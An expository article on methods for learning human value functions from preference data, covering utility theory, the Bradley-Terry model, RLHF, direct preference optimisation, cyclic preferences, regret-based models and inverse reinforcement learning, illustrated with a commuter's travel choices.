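# Learning human value functions from preference data: methods, assumptions and data requirements

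## What it means to learn a person's values from data

A person's value function assigns to each situation a number for how good that situation is according to that person. Nobody can observe this function directly, but people can observe evidence of it, such as which dish someone picks from a menu, how many stars someone gives a film, or which way someone drives home. Value learning attempts to infer the function from such evidence. Economists use it to forecast demand for services that do not exist yet. Robot designers use it because, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, it is hard to specify a goal that always leads to the behaviour the designer wanted. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a scoring function to them, and then train the model to produce answers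 that score well. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics of this procedure, most of which predates chatbots.

### Preference and utility

Suppose Maria can cycle, take the bus or walk home from her office. She likes cycling best, then the bus, then the long walk. These are preferences in the sense common to philosophy and economics, because they are one person's evaluations and they compare one thing with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes them from the claim that cycling is good, which makes no comparison, and from the claim that cycling is better than the bus whatever anyone thinks, which doesn't depend on a particular person's view.

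A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options Maria prefers. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means, for example, that if she ranks cycling at least as high as the bus, and the bus at least as high as walking, then she ranks cycling at least as high as walking.

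Ordinal utilities show only the order of a person's preferences, so their averages are meaningless, which matters when outcomes depend on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles. The first has an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the second has an even chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order counts, we can relabel the 5 as a 10, which raises the second average to 5 and makes the second gamble look better.

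A cardinal utility function also represents how far apart the options are. The usual way to construct one, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to ask about gambles. Suppose Maria can either take the bus or try the bicycle rack, which is sometimes empty. If it is empty, she will have missed the bus and will have to walk. We ask her what chance of finding a bicycle would make her indifferent between trying the rack and taking the bus. If she says 3/4, and we set the utility of walking to 0 and cycling to 1, then the bus has a utility of 0.75, which is the average utility of trying the rack (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0). If she said 1/10 instead, the bus would have a utility of 0.1, barely better than walking.

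The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiply every value by 4 and add 1, the three options get 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 0.75 and 1, but the gap between walking and the bus is still three times the gap between the bus and the bicycle. The scale doesn't show whether Maria enjoys any of these journeys. A colleague with the same ranking and the same answer about the rack might find all three miserable, and no choice among them, with or without gambles, would reveal the difference. The construction also assumes that Maria judges a gamble by its average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that her preferences can be represented this way if they satisfy certain further conditions, but real people's preferences may not satisfy them.

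### Rewards, returns and policies

So far, we have treated each journey as a single item with a single number. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, breaks a journey into steps. Its standard description of a task is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto define in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. This process has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state and reward, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. If yesterday's snow affects whether tonight's bus will come, the state must include the snow.

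The reward is the number that the agent receives at each step. In Maria's case, a step is ten minutes, and she receives −1 for each step on the way and +6 for reaching home. The return is the sum of the rewards over a sequence of steps. Cycling takes one step and has a return of 5. The bus takes two steps, one of them spent waiting, and has a return of 4. Walking takes five steps and has a return of 1. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, or with what probability. "Try the rack, and walk if it is empty" is a policy, and its expected return is 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4, the same as the bus. These returns are the utilities from the last section, now calculated as sums of rewards.

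Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and at γ = 0.9 the bus is worth 3.5 while the policy of trying the rack is worth about 3.7. Maria, who was indifferent, should now try the rack. Her rewards are the same as before, so anyone who wants to infer them from her choices has to know the discount rate or estimate it too.

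The meaning of "reward" varies between sources. Sutton and Barto attach the reward to a step. Jeon and colleagues use the word for the number assigned to a whole trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Zeng and colleagues treat "reward" and "utility" as the same thing.

The phrase "value function" is easier to misread. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward for an agent that follows the policy. Maria's office has a value of 4 if she always takes the bus and a value of 1 if she always walks, although the office and her tastes are the same in both cases. Because value is a forecast, it can also differ from the immediate reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves at random over a grid, and one cell pays 10 for any move out of it. The value of that cell is only 8.8, because the move takes the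 agent close to the edge, where it will probably run into penalties.

A person's value function, by contrast, is an evaluation of situations that does not depend on what the person will do next. Maria prefers cycling to walking even on the evenings when she walks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert complains that "value" is similarly used for both an estimate of future reward and a moral principle, and that papers do not always distinguish the two. Some writers connect them deliberately. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) conjectures that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake. Even if this hypothesis about the brain is true, the two definitions remain distinct. Here, "value function" without further qualification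 means the person's evaluation.

### The evidence people give

Maria can supply evidence about her values in several forms:

- A comparison: asked to choose between the bus and the walk, she picks the bus.
- A rating: she gives the bus seven out of ten.
- A demonstration: she goes home in her usual way while her telephone records the route.
- A correction: a navigation program proposes the main road, and she drags the line over to the canal path.
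- A similarity judgement: she considers a ferry crossing more like a bus ride than like a bicycle ride.

Unlike the others, the similarity judgement by itself contains nothing about good or bad. It becomes informative once we know something about how she values buses.

Many other kinds of data are implicitly choices. Jeon and colleagues describe them by the set of options the person chose from and a mapping from each option to a course of events that has a value. For example, someone who hits a robot's off switch could instead have left it alone. Pressing it corresponds to whatever the robot had done up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it alone corresponds to whatever the robot was about to do. Pressing the switch therefore amounts to a comparison between two trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the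 same scheme to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

The scheme also explains why some evidence rules out more candidate reward functions than other evidence. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, and each candidate has three weights, one each for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A person who prefers a route around the rug to one over it rules out every candidate on which walking on the rug is good, but reveals nothing about the goal, because both routes end there. A person who demonstrates the route around the rug has implicitly rejected every other route, including those that never reach the goal, and so rules out more candidates. However, the learner has to guess which options the demonstrator had. If the buses were on strike on the evening that Maria walked home, a learner that assumes she could have taken one will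 draw the wrong conclusion. Demonstrations can also be slow and difficult to give, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes, which is part of the appeal of asking for comparisons or ratings.

### Four ingredients

Data alone do not determine a value function. Every method adds a choice model, a class of candidate functions and a test.

The choice model is an assumption about how a person's values relate to what they choose, say or do. People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same option, which the simplest model, in which they always pick the option they value more, cannot explain. Most methods therefore add a random term to the value of each option and assume that the person picks the option with the larger total. One assumption about the random terms gives the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring A to B depend only on the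 difference between their values.

The method searches a set of candidate functions. These might be weighted sums of a few features, such as minutes, fare and number of changes, or all the functions that a large neural network can compute. If rain is not among the features, the method cannot learn that Maria hates cycling in it, however much data it has. Researchers test the fitted function on evidence they did not use to fit it, most often by using it to predict new choices.

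*From Weights to Words* (2026) has all four parts. The data are judgements about which of two actions is better in a moral dilemma, and the choice model is Bradley-Terry. The candidate value functions are weighted sums of features, which a fixed language encoder (a program that turns text into a list of numbers) computes from the description of the dilemma and the action. The test is how accurately the fitted weights predict people's judgements on new choices.

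A model can predict a total correctly and still be wrong about the choices behind it. In the early 1970s, before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway opened, the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed travellers around San Francisco, fitted a model of their individual choices, and predicted that the railway would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. Looking back in Access Magazine, McFadden called his forecast to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because the model had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses once the railway was running. Presumably these errors largely cancelled out in the total, but a planner who had used the same model to decide whether stations needed car parks would have gone wrong.

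Each ingredient rests on implicit assumptions, which later sections examine. The choice model's assumptions are the most contentious. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that view nobody can choose against a preference, so there are no mistakes to allow for. Sotala cites an experiment that makes this hard to accept. Children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, knowing that they will receive the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with five. A learner that treated each pointing as a considered choice of outcome would conclude that these children want fewer treats. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgement that explains choice. Any method that tries to separate what people want from their errors needs some such distinction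 between preference and choice.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of weighing goods by their probability appears in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which Lambert takes as a starting point, and Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed. Economists long understood utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure it accurately and that social scientists should use only the order of preferences. Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern then derived magnitudes from preferences between gambles, but these represented preferences rather than amounts of pleasure. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced randomness in a 1927 model that, as *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes it, adds normally distributed noise to a common utility. McFadden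 drew on Thurstone and on later work by Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce to build discrete choice analysis, now a standard tool in transport planning and marketing. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, as LessWrong's *Value Learning* recounts, that an artificial agent should start with a probability distribution over many possible utility functions and narrow it down as evidence comes in.

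### One task or a whole life

Dewey and McFadden set out to learn very different things. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano describes a spectrum. At the narrow end, a system learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or wants to fix a bug without introducing new ones. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person has died. A narrow learner would find out that Maria dislikes changing buses, while an ambitious one would have to work out whether she should move house, how much of her own comfort she would give up for other people's, and what she would want done with technologies not yet invented.

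In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) argues that a system that imitates people can at best match them, whereas one that knows what they care about could find better ways to achieve it. But evidence of what people care about is missing where a system would need to go beyond imitation. People are unsure, and often inconsistent, about how to balance their own welfare against that of others, and Christiano doubts that there is always a single fact about what they want. In a later essay, *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah adds that people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations nobody has met. Even successful ambitious value learning would not be enough to make a system safe. Shah's definition allows unlimited computing power and data, including data on how people would behave in any simulated world. Without these, a system might act on its estimate of human values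 before the estimate has settled, or rely on it in conditions where it no longer holds.

Narrow learning avoids most of this because it aims only at the behaviour someone wants in a limited domain, and the result is not expected to extend to new circumstances. The objection is that machines able to make far better long-term plans than people will eventually need long-term goals. Christiano replies that narrow learning may achieve more than it seems to. People plainly want, in the short run, to keep control of the systems they use and to understand better what they want, and a system could learn those aims without settling questions about the distant future. It could also help a person deliberate with fewer mistakes, and a good outcome could then be defined as one the person would judge good after long deliberation. This leaves the hard judgements to the person rather than the system, but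 it depends on the system having correctly learned what counts as control and what counts as a mistake.

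## Comparisons: from "I prefer this one" to a score

Maria could cycle or take the bus on each of 100 evenings, and she cycled on 73 of them. An ordinal utility function can represent that she usually prefers cycling, but not how close the split was. A choice model converts the 73 to 27 split into a difference between the values of the two options.

### From a split to a gap

In Thurstone's model, cycling is worth v(A) + ε(A) to Maria on a given evening and the bus is worth v(B) + ε(B), where the ε's are random disturbances that depend on things like her mood and the wind. The larger the gap v(A) − v(B), the more rarely the disturbances reverse her choice. If they come independently from a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, instead of Thurstone's normal curve, the probability that she cycles has a simple form:

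P(A over B) = σ(v(A) − v(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a wider family of models that treat each answer's quality as a random variable.

Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an assumption about choices alone. Under his choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If Maria cycles three times as often as she takes the bus, she should still do so when a ferry is running. Let w(A) be the odds of choosing A over a fixed, arbitrarily chosen reference option. The axiom implies that the odds of A over B are w(A)/w(B) in every set of options, so the probability of choosing A from a set is w(A) divided by the sum of all the w's in the set. Since w(A) is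 positive, it equals e^v(A) for some number v(A). With two options, the probability of choosing A is e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The usual way to estimate the gap is to find the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If Maria cycles with probability p, the logarithm of the probability of her 100 choices is

73 ln p + 27 ln(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.73. The gap is therefore ln(73/27), or about 1. Its standard error is about 0.2, so 100 evenings determine it only roughly. When there are many options, the log-likelihood has one term for each judgement, ln σ(v(winner) − v(loser)), and a computer searches for the scores that maximise the total.

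Adding a third option makes the model testable. If Maria also prefers the bus to walking 73 times in 100, the two gaps add up to 2, and the model predicts that she will cycle rather than walk 88 times in 100. Thurstone's normal curve predicts 89. The two models differ more when one option is strongly preferred. For a gap five times as large as the one between cycling and the bus, Bradley-Terry predicts that she will choose the lower-scored option about seven times in a thousand, and the normal curve predicts about once. If Maria had cycled on all 100 evenings, no finite gap would fit best, because a larger one would always make her choices slightly more probable. The scores would then need a limit that doesn't come from the data.

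### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

Maria's three journeys can each have their own score. Chatbot answers are too numerous for that, and most of them are new, so developers train a neural network to compute a score r(x, y) from a prompt x and an answer y. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design, the network starts as a copy of the language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. For each pair of answers that a judge has compared, training reduces the loss

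−ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

which is the negative of the log-likelihood term above. Suppose that the network scores the preferred answer 1 higher than the rejected one. It has given the judge's choice a probability of 0.73, and the training step pushes the two scores apart with a weight of 0.27. If it had scored them the other way round, the weight would be 0.73. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the network gets wrong.

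*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and proves that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt does not change any predicted preference. So a poem that scores 5 is not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 3 for a different prompt.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. They propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley-Terry models and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. The right order is enough for a system that writes several answers and keeps the best. But reinforcement learning maximises an average score, and stretching the scores at one end can change which average is larger, as with the two gambles in the first section.

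### The experiments of 2017

According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. The early experiments used small problems or hand-designed features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to neural networks and much harder tasks. People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They marked one clip as better, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them. A network learned to predict a reward for each step by fitting these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the total reward of each clip. Meanwhile, the agent trained to increase its predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplied new clips.

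Christiano and colleagues changed the Bradley-Terry formula in one respect, by assuming that 10 per cent of responses were random, because people occasionally press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. The original formula makes mistakes very unlikely when the gap is large, with a chance of about 1 in 22,000 at a gap of 10. The change raises that chance to 1 in 20, which keeps a single slip from distorting the scores.

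On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent's performance close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the true score, because people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour.

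They then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. The reward network had learned from clips of an unskilled player and captured only part of the goal. On the robotics tasks, fitting the network to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to numerical totals, whose scale varied widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

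### Leaving out the separate score

A developer who has trained a reward model normally uses reinforcement learning to tune the language model, raising its average score while penalising it for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do this without a separate reward model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π₀(y|x) be the same probability for the starting model. The aim is to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best policy for this aim is

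π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can be solved for the score:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the term with Z(x) cancels. Substituting the remaining terms into the loss from the previous section gives a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on this loss. The score is implicit in the model, and an answer scores highly if the tuned model gives it much more often than the starting model did.

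The constant β determines how strongly a preference of 73 to 27 affects the tuned model. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often. With β = 1, the ideal tuned model gives them in the ratio 73 to 27, matching the judges' preferences. With β = 0.5 the ratio is about 7 to 1, and with β = 0.1 it is about 20,000 to 1. A mild preference in the data can therefore become a near-certainty in the model's behaviour. The same is true of reinforcement learning with the same β.

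Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to six billion parameters. It matched or beat reinforcement learning on the quality of summaries and single-turn dialogue, and was simpler to run. But if judges always prefer the same answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it was when Maria cycled every evening. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that a variant called identity preference optimisation aims instead at a fixed gap. They add that a fixed set of training comparisons must cover whatever the model might come to say, much as the Pong agent needed comparisons of its later play. One remedy is to generate new answers with the tuned model, collect comparisons of them, and train again.

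### How developers collect comparisons now

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, reports that most large training programmes still rely mainly on choices between two answers. Judges are often also asked how strongly they prefer one answer. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. Nearly everyone then reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss.

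The survey's own analysis offers some support for this. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people gave choices, scores and written comments, the choices contained most of the information needed to recover the overall preference, and the scores and comments added little. But the analysis looked only at recovering the preference itself, so scores may still add information about how much better one answer is.

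Some pairs no longer come from people. Language models label pairs according to written principles, and programs can produce both the pair and the label. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use lower-case letters and once without it, then uses a few lines of code to confirm which answer obeys. The pair reflects a rule the developer chose, and nobody has judged which description is better. Human comparisons remain expensive, with a typical contract at about $500,000 by Lambert's estimate, and buyers discard much of the first batches. Companies seldom publish their instructions to judges, so outsiders can't check whether a finished model reflects them.

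### Similar options and strong preferences

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a preference from its consistency. Suppose two buses to Maria's street leave the same stop at the same time, and she always takes the one that is a penny cheaper. The fitted gap between the buses is larger than the gap of 1 between cycling and the bus, although she would hardly notice losing the penny. The error comes from assuming that each option has its own independent disturbance. Rain makes both buses more attractive, so it cancels out when she compares them, and even a tiny difference in price determines her choice.

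The same assumption fails in a standard puzzle from economics. Suppose that Maria cycles half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which she doesn't care about. All three options have equal scores, so Luce's formula gives each a probability of one third and predicts that she will take a bus two thirds of the time, up from half. But she would surely still cycle half the time and divide the other half between the two buses. Her odds of cycling rather than taking the red bus would then go from 1:1 to 2:1, which the choice axiom forbids.

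Pairwise data would not expose this failure. Maria picks each option half the time in all three pairs (cycling or red bus, cycling or blue bus, red bus or blue bus), so three equal scores fit perfectly. Errors arise when those scores are used to predict a choice among all three options, or when scores are fitted to such choices. If Maria cycled half the time and took each bus a quarter of the time, the fitted score for cycling would be ln 2, or about 0.7, higher than the score for either bus. Image generators that ask users to pick a favourite from several pictures could produce the same error whenever two of the pictures are nearly alike.

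Economists solve this puzzle by letting similar options share part of their disturbance. In a nested logit model, for example, Maria first chooses between cycling and taking a bus, and then between buses. However, the modeller has to know or estimate which options belong together.

Measuring how strong a preference is requires different evidence. A graded scale provides some, if developers keep the grades. Response times might provide more, because people usually decide faster when the options are further apart in value. But response times would not help with the penny, because choosing the cheaper of two identical buses is quick even though little depends on it. Asking Maria what risk of missing the bus she would accept to save a penny would show how little the penny matters to her.

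### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in two out of three choices. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score, so it predicts a 50 per cent chance of either choice in every pair.

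Whether people have such preferences is disputed. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered participants every pair from a set of five gambles, 20 times each, and reported that some participants chose in cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show in *Transitivity of Preferences* how this could happen without any cyclic preference. In their example, a student notices that for each pair of meeting places, his adviser favours one two times out of three: the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking on any one day is transitive.

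A mixture of transitive rankings can produce only some patterns, however. For any three options, it must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and other studies, violations were no more frequent than chance would produce. *Risky decision making* cites several failed attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern.

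The number of cycles in someone's choices is also an unreliable measure of how well a ranking fits those choices. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes that researchers report an "intransitivity ratio" for this purpose. But Regenwetter and colleagues point out that if someone always chooses the larger of two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception, that exception creates one three-number cycle if 0 beats 2 and a hundred if 0 beats 101.

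Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate cycles from noise. If cycles came from near-indifference, at least one choice in each should be slow. They examined two existing sets of repeated choices between gambles. In the first, participants' majority choices formed a cycle in 21 per cent of the cases where one was possible, and in just over half of these cycles every choice was fast. In the second, the figures were 15 per cent and 90 per cent. This rough check would not rule out a case like that of the adviser, who may decide quickly every day. Their full test also uses choice frequencies, and they argue that no mixture of transitive rankings can explain the cycles it finds. Typically, people accepted a series of small cuts in a prize for slightly better odds, and then accepted much worse odds to get the large prize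 back. So some cycles are probably real, at least among gambles that laboratories offer repeatedly.

A learner can model the adviser's preferences by including the day in the description of each choice, which gives every day its own scores. A true cycle requires a model that compares two options without scoring each one separately. The most direct approach is to feed both answers into one network that predicts the winner. This network can represent any pattern of preferences, but ranking 10 answers takes 45 comparisons instead of 10 scores, and the prediction can change with the order of the two answers.

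*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by giving each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, (a, b) for the first and (c, d) for the second, and the log-odds of preferring the first are ad − bc. If b and d are the same constant, the log-odds reduce to a difference between scores, as in Bradley-Terry. If three answers are instead represented by points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each answer beats the next around the circle about 70 per cent of the time.

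On cyclic test sets this model was right every time, while Bradley-Terry was right for 50 to 63 per cent of pairs. But Zhang and colleagues built those cycles from ratings on separate criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, so the test shows what the model can represent, not how often people's preferences cycle. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the model raised the average from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a small language model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with a larger one. Chatbots trained with it won more comparisons against a reference model than chatbots trained with Bradley-Terry scores. They also wrote longer answers, and after three rounds of training they did worse in all four comparisons once the scoring corrected for length.

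*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach also cannot always represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. In the circle example, a fourth answer can beat the other three only if they all lie in the half-circle ahead of it, which is impossible when the three are evenly spaced. Longer lists of numbers allow such a winner for some cycles, but the paper proves that no fixed length works for every cycle. Its own model adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic part, so that a clearly better answer can simply have a high score. This improved results on RewardBench 2, a later version of the test, by 1.2 per cent with a small model.

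If preferences go in a circle, no option is best. Developers can look instead for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, that policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. This is a sensible rule for behaviour, but it is not a value function because it does not measure how good any of the answers is.

### What people compare when they judge behaviour

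Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Suppose viewers compare two clips of Maria on an evening when she has no bicycle. In one she waits ten minutes at the bus stop, and in the other she walks the first ten minutes of the long way home. Each clip contains one step with a reward of −1, so the model predicts that they will split evenly. Most people would probably prefer the wait, because the bus is about to come.

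Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. The two models are

summed reward: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

regret: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

and, when chance plays no part,

regret of a clip = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

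where V is the best return available from a state onward. At the office, V is 4, the return from taking the bus. After the wait it is 5, so the regret is 4 − (−1 + 5) = 0. After ten minutes of walking it is 2, so the regret is 4 − (−1 + 2) = 3. The regret model therefore predicts that 95 per cent of viewers will prefer the wait. When outcomes do depend on chance, regret measures the quality of each decision by its expected return, so a good decision that turns out badly has no regret.

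Knox and colleagues prove that regret has an advantage with unlimited data. Suppose that judges compare every possible pair of clips of some fixed length, infinitely often, and choose according to the regret model. Then any reward function and discount rate that best fit their choices have exactly the same optimal policies as the true ones. This is because clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal. The theorem guarantees the right behaviour, but not the right value for every situation.

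Summed reward offers no such guarantee. If we add 2 to the reward for each of Maria's steps, all clips of the same length gain equally and no comparison changes. But every ten minutes on the road now has a reward of +1, so the best policy is never to go home. Comparisons can also leave the best policy undetermined when judges never err. Suppose that a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one is equally likely to give −10 or a positive reward. These judges rank the positive reward first, 0 second and −10 last, whether the positive reward is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if it is more than 10. If the judges were sometimes inconsistent, the frequency of their inconsistency would show how large the gaps between rewards are. Finally, if each clip is a single step, as developers usually treat a chatbot's answer, the comparisons contain no information about the discount rate.

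To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model's average loss on choices it had not been fitted to was 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people made. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there was little data. Both models succeeded with large amounts of data, although the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model.

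These participants knew the rewards and had practised the game. The regret model depends on such knowledge because it assumes that judges can recognise a good decision. A viewer who doesn't know the bus timetable may well prefer the clip of Maria walking to the one of her standing still, because she seems to make progress only when she walks. A learner using either formula would then draw the wrong conclusion about what that viewer values.

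## Demonstrations: inferring aims from behaviour

Unlike a comparison, a demonstration can be collected without asking Maria a question. Her phone records how she rides home, and a learner infers what she must care about to ride that way. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by reversing ordinary planning, which computes a policy from a reward function. It tries a reward function, computes how a person with those rewards would behave, compares this with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the rewards until the two match.

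Inferring how much Maria dislikes traffic lets a learner plan a route for her to any destination. Copying her behaviour would be simpler, but a copy of her ride home wouldn't help when she wants to visit the dentist.

Suppose Maria has three cycle routes home, all equally long. She can take the busy main road, or follow the canal to a bridge and choose there between the towpath and the park. Over 100 evenings, she takes the main road 20 times and each of the quiet routes 40 times. The learner has to estimate one number, θ, the reward for taking the main road if the quiet routes have a reward of 0. A negative θ means she dislikes traffic.

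### Requiring the behaviour to be optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. A policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would improve it. When rewards depend only on the state, this gives a condition that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the definition of an optimal policy:

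average V after the observed action ≥ average V after any other action

Here V is the expected return from the next state for someone who keeps following the observed policy. Since V is a weighted sum of the rewards, these conditions are linear inequalities, which standard software can solve.

Too many reward functions satisfy these conditions. If all rewards are zero, for example, every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore look for rewards that make the observed actions better than the next-best ones by the largest total margin. They also penalise large rewards, which favours simple reward functions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

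If Maria had taken the canal every evening, any θ of 0 or less would satisfy the conditions, and the margin would keep growing as θ fell. The estimate would then depend on the penalty and limits the researcher set. In fact, she uses all three routes, which are all optimal only if θ is 0. A method that assumes every choice is optimal would therefore estimate θ as 0, meaning that she doesn't mind traffic, even though she avoids it on four evenings out of five.

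Later large-margin methods tolerate some violations and require a larger margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstration, but they still look for a reward function that scores the demonstrated behaviour clearly above the alternatives. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real demonstrations are noisy and that the features always leave out something the person cared about.

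### Probabilities over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability for every candidate reward function. The learner starts with a prior distribution and raises the probability of candidates that make the observed actions likely. The choice model is

P(a in state s) = e^Q(s, a) / (sum of e^Q(s, a′) over all available actions a′)

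where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards. This is a form of Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often, so that mistakes are random and costly ones are rare.

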